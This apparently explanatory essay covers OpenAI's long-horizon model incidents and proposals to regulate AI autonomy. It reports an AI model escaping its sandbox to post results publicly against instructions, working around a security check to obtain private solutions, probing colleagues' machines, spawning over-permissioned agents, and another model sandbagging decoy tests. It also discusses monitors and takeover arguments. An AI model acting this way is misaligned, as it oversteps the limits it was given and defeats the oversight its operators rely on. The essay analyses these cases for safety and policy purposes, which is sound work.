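In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had built the general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored internal use, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes what went wrong and what the company changed before restoring access.

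### What the model did

One incident happened during an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a method that significantly improved the result. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Doing so required getting out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up on submitting, but this one spent an hour finding a way out.

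The sandbox's block on outside access was a strong sign that the model wasn't supposed to post publicly. Before it reached that block, the model could have confused two sets of instructions, as a person might.

The post did no obvious harm, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. Staff quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. If the result had been dangerous, closing the submission would not have stopped it from spreading.

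In another incident, the model was assigned a problem and found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to get them, and when a security check blocked the attempt, it worked around the check. It described this openly in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning.

### How long runs create risk

OpenAI thinks persistence is risky partly because a model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per hour of breaking a rule. The chance of at least one breach is 33% over 40 hours and 63% over 100 hours. Yet a developer who ran 50 one-hour tests would have a 60% chance of seeing no breach.

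This calculation assumes that the hourly risk stays the same. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, so the risk may grow. If it rose to 5% an hour after the first eight hours, the chance of a breach over 40 hours would be 82% instead of 33%. Tests lasting eight hours or less couldn't detect that increase.

Forgetting is also a lack of ability, since a model that has lost track of an instruction can break it without any tendency to disobey. When OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, it stayed aligned for longer.

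OpenAI's other explanation is that each step in a series can look acceptable even when the steps together produce an outcome nobody would have approved. For example, an employee whose job includes looking up customer records could copy the whole customer list one record at a time. Many safety controls for AI judge each action separately, blocking forbidden ones and prompting the user about sensitive ones. A model that works for days can also learn what these controls fail to detect.

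### The repairs and the replay

OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It added a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users better ways to inspect long sessions.

Leaving the decision to the user is practical, since the user knows what the task requires. But the user also wants the task finished, and may get used to dismissing false alarms. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been tuning them to interrupt less.

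To check the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of these, the model started another agent with looser permissions than the job needed. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In a third, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. The last two were mild partly because the attempts failed.

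This is fairly weak evidence that the repairs worked, and all of it comes from OpenAI's account of its own model. OpenAI gives no figures for how many situations it replayed or what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught. It acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's choices vary and the reconstructed setting is imperfect. Replaying known failures is also a poor test for new kinds of failure, which were the original problem. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but it is hard to know how reassuring that is without the number of sessions.

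The repairs also did not cover other work, including the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In August, OpenAI said it had focused monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it had considered the riskiest.

### Would any threshold have fired?

No threshold OpenAI had in July 2026 would clearly have required the safeguards it added. The table compares the model with the closest rules.

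| OpenAI's rule | How the model compares | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| High in cybersecurity | It escaped a sandbox, but OpenAI's account gives no cyber rating | Safeguards against misalignment, but only for large-scale internal use |
| Critical in cybersecurity | No model had this rating until Astra in September | A halt to development until OpenAI specifies sufficient safeguards |
| High in AI self-improvement | One better training method is far less than a capable assistant for every researcher | Security against theft |
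| Long-range Autonomy | Probably relevant, but a research category with no threshold | A report on misalignment safeguards, if the model is High or Critical elsewhere |
| Undermining Safeguards | A close match, but also a research category | Safeguards that hold up against the behaviour, if the model is High or Critical elsewhere |
| Loss of control, Tier 2 | It worked around a check, but openly | No specific safeguard |

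The Undermining Safeguards category is unusual because OpenAI defines it by propensity as well as ability, so it would cover a model's tendency to work around limits. But it has no effect on a model that falls below High in every tracked category.

The framework behind the loss-of-control tiers covers some internal use, but only for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. One of OpenAI's examples of Tier 2 is a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive, which is close to what happened. But Tier 2 also requires that the model can reliably evade detection, and this model told the user what it was doing.

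The cyber rating matters most because cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, as Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. But OpenAI and its critics disagree about when those safeguards are required. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, without the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked.

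Yet OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes a model that can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI reserves "long-range autonomy" for models that could carry out a severe attack alone. But without a threshold, outsiders can't check OpenAI's judgement. After the Hugging Face break-in, safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines.

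If OpenAI's reading is right, long-range autonomy already helps determine whether a High cyber model needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour. This is a good reason to define an autonomy threshold, in hours or some other measure. The long-running model probably comes much closer to meeting such a threshold than GPT-5.3-Codex did.

A defender of domain thresholds can answer that none of them should have been triggered. A leaked training trick and an attempt to cheat on a problem fall far short of OpenAI's bar for severe harm. The pause fits better under another provision of OpenAI's framework, a promise to review its safeguards when there is evidence that they aren't working as expected. That promise applies whatever a model's rating.

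### Capability, propensity or a weak sandbox

These failures support the case for a horizon threshold because they appeared when models began working for longer, while OpenAI was still using tests that hadn't captured such behaviour. The model would very likely have crossed an eight-hour threshold. It might also have crossed a 40-hour threshold, although one famous proof doesn't establish a 50% success rate on tasks that long. Crossing either threshold could have prompted OpenAI to run longer tests before staff started using the model.

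The main objection to a horizon threshold is that it would probably have given the same result before the pause and after the model's return. OpenAI changed how the model behaved and how closely the company watched it, but presumably not its ability to do long tasks. Any reduction in risk therefore probably came without a drop in the capability that the threshold measures. Better memory for instructions might even raise a model's time horizon while making it safer.

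It is less clear how far propensity explains the difference from earlier models. OpenAI reports that the earlier models were less persistent and didn't find a weakness in the sandbox, but they might have found one if they had kept looking. OpenAI could test this by telling an earlier model to look for a way out of a secure copy of the sandbox and giving it the same amount of time, one hour. If the model succeeded, the main change would be in propensity. If it tried and failed, capability would have mattered too. OpenAI's account doesn't include such a comparison.

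Others blame containment. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, apparently on the Hugging Face break-in. Ptacek believes an openly available model from 2025 could manage that kind of escape if equipped for hacking, and thinks the escape surprises only people who assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes. If the long-running model's sandbox was just as weak, a capability threshold low enough to catch the escape would have flagged many models a year earlier, and fixing the sandbox would have been more useful.

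But Ptacek describes a model that someone has set up to break into systems. The long-running model escaped its sandbox while trying to submit a contest entry, and that took a tendency to ignore the barrier as well as the skill to get past it. A stronger sandbox would have stopped this attempt, but it would also have to withstand a model that can keep looking for a way out for days.

Propensity and weak containment probably explain the misbehaviour better than capability does, while the length of the runs helps explain why the tests missed it. Length here means running time, not time horizon. The sandbox escape took the model an hour, so a test that stopped after 20 minutes would have missed it. A developer could therefore require propensity tests to last as long as the longest runs it plans to allow, without estimating the time horizon, in hours of human work, at which a model becomes dangerous.

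### Do long tasks produce long-term goals?

Some people also worry that training models on long tasks might give them long-term goals of their own. Rohin Shah, who leads alignment and safety work on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, considers this possible but not the likeliest outcome. He gave this as his personal view on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The interview was recorded in December 2025, so he wasn't responding to OpenAI's account.

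Shah accepts that developers could easily end up accidentally training a model to deceive. But he expects reinforcement learning to cover tasks lasting "a week or a month at most", not a year. Because this training rewards a high score at the end of the task, his default prediction is a model that cheats to get a good score within that period. A model would need a much longer-term goal to try to take over the world. Shah concedes that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to longer ones, and knows of no argument that rules this out.

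The incidents at OpenAI fit Shah's prediction fairly well. Taking other systems' solutions is a shortcut to a good result, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had a goal beyond finishing its tasks. Shah also points out that a well-aligned model would pursue intermediate aims that help with almost any goal. By that reasoning, a model's search for more access is only weak evidence that its goals are bad.

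*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, an earlier essay, offers a reply. It counts an AI as wanting an outcome, "in the behaviorist sense", if the AI reaches that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. Long tasks tend to involve unexpected obstacles, so a model that completes them reliably will tend to want things in this sense.

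The long-running model's persistence in trying to submit its contest entry is a small example. But the reply is about how hard a model is to divert, so it doesn't fully answer Shah's argument about how far ahead a model's goals extend, since a model could be very hard to stop for a week without having any plans beyond that week.

Shah's argument also depends on training tasks staying short. OpenAI writes that a model's actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks", but it is describing how people use models, not how it trains them. If developers start training on tasks that last many months, the gap between what training rewards and a dangerous long-term goal will shrink.

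Even if Shah is right, a model with only short-term goals can do considerable damage. Neither the contest entry nor the Hugging Face break-in required a model to have goals beyond its current task. Shah's argument is a reason to worry less about takeover, but it doesn't make long unsupervised runs safe.

Shah also expects developers to see many problems early enough to work on them, and OpenAI did find these failures while few people were using the model. But Shah allows that a model might behave well until it is powerful enough to misbehave successfully. Limited internal use would be much less likely to expose such a model than one that tells the user it is getting around a security check.

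## Proposals and laws that make general agency a trigger

Developers wrote the thresholds in these cases and could withdraw them, as Anthropic did with its autonomy checkpoint. Outside researchers and governments have also tried to make a model's general ability to plan and act a trigger. A 2024 proposal would ban the most capable planning agents. METR drafted a milder rule, in which general ability determines only when a developer must start expensive tests. EU and California rules mention autonomy, but both let developers choose the level at which it matters. The designs differ most in what a developer would have to do once a model set off the trigger.

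### A ban on capable long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. The article defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. "Long" here refers to how far ahead the goal reaches, not to METR's time horizon.

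The argument starts with agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent extremely good at getting reward would recognise that people can withhold it, so it would have a strong incentive to remove their control over the reward if it got the chance. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to long-term planners in general, since people who can switch an agent off can stop it from reaching almost any goal.

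Michael Cohen, the lead author, set out the assumptions behind this step in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. The agent must understand the world at least as well as people do and gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its reward signal could bring high reward, and trying this must not have too great a downside. Escaping human control must also be possible. Cohen doesn't claim every agent meets these conditions. He thinks some long-term planners would be "magnificent", but says nobody knows how to build those.

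In reply to this premise, Rohin Shah predicts that training on short tasks will produce models that cheat rather than models that seek lasting power. Cohen partly agrees. One of Cohen's designs is an agent that works in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it gets before the door opens, so it has no incentive to seek influence outside. But commercial agents can act on the outside world while a task is still running.

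The next premise is that testing can't show whether a capable agent is safe. An agent given a real chance to escape may succeed, while one given a fake chance may recognise the test and behave well until release. The press release for the article, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), describes such testing as likely to be "either dangerous or uninformative". Cohen expects that testers could fool agents for years and then fail with the first one that recognises the test, so a long record of successful tests would provide little assurance.

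Events in 2026 partly support this premise. OpenAI's July cyber test was dangerous because it led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's later decoy tests clearly exposed GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, but Astra's perfect record on them is weaker evidence, because Astra can underperform on tests without being detected. So tests still reveal a lot about some models, but good results become harder to interpret as models improve.

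The ban also needs a way to identify the agents it covers. Cohen would list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, estimate what resources and training would produce them, and forbid training beyond that point. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people because Cohen thinks they would act no more capably than those people.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that Cohen and colleagues suggest only one specific criterion, the computing power used in training, and don't give an amount. In the interview, Cohen mentioned ten to the power of "20 something" operations and then "30 something", which could differ by a factor of ten billion. Osogami adds that training compute is a poor guide to agents that get much of their ability by reasoning longer while they work.

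In 2024, Cohen called chatbots an "unholy hybrid" that used reinforcement learning but got most of their strength from imitating human text. Developers have since greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, so the exemption would probably cover few leading models today.

A ban on building an agent has to take effect before the agent exists. A developer would have to cancel or shrink any planned training run that exceeded the limit. Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production, which would help a regulator find such plans. But the ban offers much less guidance to a developer that discovers it has already built such an agent. This could easily happen, since OpenAI underestimated the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

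The idea of steering developers away from agents predates the *Science* article. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) used "Property X" for whatever makes advanced AI dangerous, with agent-like behaviour, planning and strategic awareness as the main candidates, and considered policies favouring systems with less of it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that long-term planning is especially dangerous because any plan to take control of humanity would probably be long and complex. They propose developing "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. Developers could still build it under a ban, but customers who want work done might not accept it as a substitute for agents.

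### A cheap general test that starts the expensive ones

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. Such a developer may treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk as long as the model scores below set limits on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and below separate limits on inexpensive tests related to weapons, cyberattack and AI research. The developer must also not have specially trained the model on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, the developer has to start full testing for dangerous capabilities.

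METR leaves the limits blank for each developer to fill in, but suggests setting those for general tests conservatively below the best scores of early 2024. It gives published results for comparison, including those for BioLP-Bench, one of the biology tests, on which the average expert scored 38.4% and OpenAI's o1 scored 33%. A developer would set its BioLP-Bench limit significantly below both scores.

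The general limit measures broad knowledge and skill more than autonomy. METR's examples are mostly short questions and programming exercises, and tests of agents are optional. The hypothetical virologist model that loses track of its task after an hour could therefore exceed the limit, while an agent that worked steadily but had little knowledge might not. A developer could add a time horizon, such as two hours, to the list. But METR's measurements take at least a week or two, so this would slow the first stage.

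Under the template, once a model exceeds a limit, the responsible team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the organisation that the stricter measures now apply. Evaluators then look for tasks that any dangerous model could do but this one can't, even after they fine-tune it and give it better tools. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the results and decide which dangers the developer can rule out. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it must halt frontier development until it can. The developer repeats the tests at least every six months, and whenever effective compute has grown fourfold.

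This is a sensible use of a general threshold because a false alarm usually leads only to a round of tests. The developer also has to forecast how much computing power would take a model past each limit, which should give it time to hire evaluators. But the design can't help leading developers decide when to start testing, because their models passed the level of early 2024 long ago. For them, METR wrote a separate *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU's code of practice.

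### Autonomy in the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models individually, and the Act's Recital 111 lists a model's "level of autonomy and scalability" among the criteria. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". General agency can therefore already trigger legal duties in the EU, but this is at the Commission's discretion, and no set level of agency triggers them.

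Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which names four risks that every provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. This part of the code mentions autonomy in several places.

| Part of the Code | Entries that bear on autonomy |
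|---|---|
| Named risks | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Capabilities | Operating autonomously, long-horizon planning, evading oversight, self-replication, automating AI research |
| Propensities | Power-seeking, acting without regard for the law, resisting changes to its goals, colluding with other AI systems |
| Circumstances | Access to tools and computing power, level of human oversight |

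The Code treats capabilities, propensities and circumstances as possible sources of risk. A provider has to consider them when it works out how harm could happen, but none triggers a safeguard by itself. Long-horizon planning could therefore count towards several risks. If a model can work alone for a week, its provider should consider how that affects the risk of a cyberattack or a weapons project as well as an escape. The provider doesn't have to choose between measuring expertise and measuring autonomy, but it does have to decide how much weight to give each.

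For each of the four named risks, the provider must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. A company following the Code therefore can't drop loss of control from its thresholds the way OpenAI dropped its autonomy category in 2025. But it can write the tiers loosely, and it is debatable whether the loss-of-control tiers OpenAI wrote for these laws are measurable.

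Providers must also estimate when their models will pass the next tier. Time horizons would suit this requirement well because they follow a steady trend. For example, a provider could set a tier at 160 hours of checkable software work and publish the date range in which it expects its models to pass it.

When a model reaches a tier, the developer has to put in place the safeguards its framework lists and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer can't proceed with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. It may also have to restrict or recall the model. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, so repeating the assessment could easily take a month.

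The Code has a shortcut similar to METR's. A developer can skip outside evaluations for a risk if the new model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on lightweight tests of both general ability and that risk. The developer must also have no reason to expect a new route to harm, or a difference in propensities that would materially raise the risk. The condition on propensities matters because a model can become riskier without becoming more capable, for example by persisting when a security check blocks it.

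The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026 by requesting information, accessing models or ordering recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Code covers models in development before release, but it is less clear how it treats a research model that a company never intends to release, like the one responsible for most of that break-in.

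### Supervision in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, includes a lack of supervision in its definition of catastrophic risk. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and the model must contribute in one of three ways.

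| What the model does | What the definition depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expertise | A model that knows virology advises a novice |
| Carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Lack of supervision | A dependable office model runs a billion-dollar fraud |
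| Evades the control of its developer or user | Loss of control | A model copies itself out of the company |

The middle row is unusual because it doesn't require rare skill. Theft includes theft by false pretence, so the law could cover a fraud made entirely of ordinary steps, if the fraud counted as a single incident.

Whether a model was supervised depends on the incident rather than on the model's abilities. If a criminal closely directed a model through a cyberattack, the attack might fall outside the definition because a person was supervising the model, even though the criminal wanted the harm. The law doesn't define "meaningful", so a court might instead decide that only responsible oversight counts.

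SB 53 lets large developers set their own capability thresholds, whether for expertise or autonomy. Those with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version notes that the bill doesn't "prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. A company could use a 40-hour threshold, a biology test or a vague description of dangerous autonomy.

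Once a model crossed the threshold, the developer would have to do whatever it had promised in its own framework. It would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessment before releasing the model. For models it uses only internally, the developer sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

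Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to rely on whistleblowers, news reports and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a bigger problem for autonomy than for biology, because developers describe their autonomy thresholds more vaguely and an outsider would find it harder to show that a company had broken its promise.

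Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These are mostly incidents that cause physical harm or a catastrophe. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't meet this definition, since nobody was hurt and the models mainly broke into systems rather than deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI's long-running model probably wouldn't either, since it told its user what it was doing. LawAI cites assessments that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

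A federal law might not fill the gap. OpenAI has proposed a policy framework to US lawmakers, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the framework gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to define thresholds or measure capabilities. In its comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR urged the government to prepare for AI that pursues goals over long periods without human help, and to require stronger security above "some threshold of capability", but did not specify the threshold.

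### Proposals that cap or grade autonomy

None of the following proposals states a threshold in hours. Anthropic's discarded two-to-eight-hour checkpoint is the clearest example of a rule that did. Osogami's proposal, the most practical alternative, would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person intervenes. The developer would give a regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The limit would need to count only actions that have an effect outside the model, such as sending a command to another system.

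The regulator would raise the limit gradually. If experience showed that sequences of up to 99 actions carried very low risk, it could allow 100. The next increase would need new evidence about sequences of 100, so the small steps wouldn't automatically add up to unlimited autonomy. An agent that reached its limit would have to stop, or continue under careful human supervision. The trigger therefore applies to a particular run, and the developer doesn't have to withdraw the model.

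Getting enough evidence would be difficult, because a developer would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 goes badly wrong. A one-in-1,000 risk would still be far too high for human extinction, which is Osogami's main concern. An agent that was waiting for a better opportunity could also behave well throughout those runs, so Cohen's objection to testing applies here too, although a person would at least check the agent regularly.

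Counting actions is also difficult. An agent could write and run a program that does a thousand things, and this might count as one action. Astra can use up to 64 subagents, and if each took 100 actions, the total would be 6,400. Osogami would count connected agents' actions together, but has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. Even so, a limit like this could have helped at OpenAI, where the long-running model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox. A person who reviewed its work halfway through might have stopped it.

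In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring a model's tendency to act independently instead of the number of actions it takes. They divide agency into how firmly a model keeps its preferences, how readily it works without asking for help, and how persistently it pursues a goal. They argue that existing benchmarks, including METR's time horizons, measure agency and intelligence together. To separate the two, they propose training simple detectors to recognise each trait in the model's internal activity, and using the same signals to strengthen or weaken the trait.

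Regulators could then set lower limits for sensitive fields and a ceiling above which development or deployment must stop. A developer whose model exceeded a limit could reduce the model's persistence and test it again, which is much more targeted than withdrawing it. The idea also fits the evidence that Astra was more capable than Sol but attacked far fewer decoys. But Boddy and Joseph haven't tested their method or suggested where the ceiling should be. Reducing persistence would probably also make an agent worse at long tasks, so developers would have a commercial reason to resist.

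The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends sorting AI systems into tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence, with stricter standards as the risk increases. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* argues that nobody should build systems that are high in all three until developers can guarantee the systems are secure. Requiring all three traits would exempt a narrow but highly autonomous system, such as a chess program, but fewer and fewer commercial agents, since companies are trying to improve all three together.

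### Would a general trigger catch nearly every useful agent?

The main practical objection to these proposals is that customers pay for the ability to carry out long tasks. An eight-hour horizon threshold would have covered Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and most people use such models for ordinary work. Cohen admits that a ban would stop some harmless systems. Cohen thinks better research could reduce the number stopped, but that waiting for it would be too risky for governments.

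General triggers also tend to catch more models over time. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed its rules would cover about 5 to 15 providers, but they warn that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing limit within a few years. A threshold set in hours would have the same problem, since cheaper models eventually match the time horizons of today's leading models. Regulators could justify raising the limit only if the danger had fallen, and a model doesn't become safer just because its competitors have improved.

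How much this matters depends on what a false alarm costs.

| Design | Would a leading 2026 agent set it off? | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on long-term planners | Unclear, since nobody has set the level | Nobody gets to build a useful system |
| METR's general threshold | Yes, at the level of early 2024 | A round of tests, and a halt if security isn't ready |
| EU loss-of-control tier | Depends on the developer's tiers | More safeguards, and perhaps a delayed release |
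| SB 53 | Depends on the developer's thresholds | Whatever the developer promised |
| Osogami's limit on actions | Yes, on any run that is long enough | A person's time to review the work |

Suppose 20 models cross a general threshold and only one is dangerous. A ban would block 19 harmless models to stop it. A month of testing would only delay those 19 and might identify the dangerous one, so it is better than a ban if the tests work. If Cohen is right that tests won't work on sufficiently capable agents, the month would achieve little and the case for a ban would be stronger. The false-alarm objection therefore depends heavily on how long tests keep working as agents become more capable.

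Developers can also limit what an agent may do without knowing which agents are dangerous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design choice rather than an inevitable result of greater capability. An opinion piece in Common Dreams proposes tying safeguards to an agent's powers, such as holding passwords, running code or spending money. Under that approach, a model that summarises memos would face light rules even if it could work for a week, while a weaker one with access to a company's live systems would need stricter controls. Another reason to look beyond the model is that much of a system's ability now comes from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

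Limits on permissions are most effective against accidents and a model's own misbehaviour, because the company running the agent wants them to work. They do little against a criminal who runs a stolen or openly available model and can grant it any permission. To address that danger, someone still has to decide whether the model is too capable to release.
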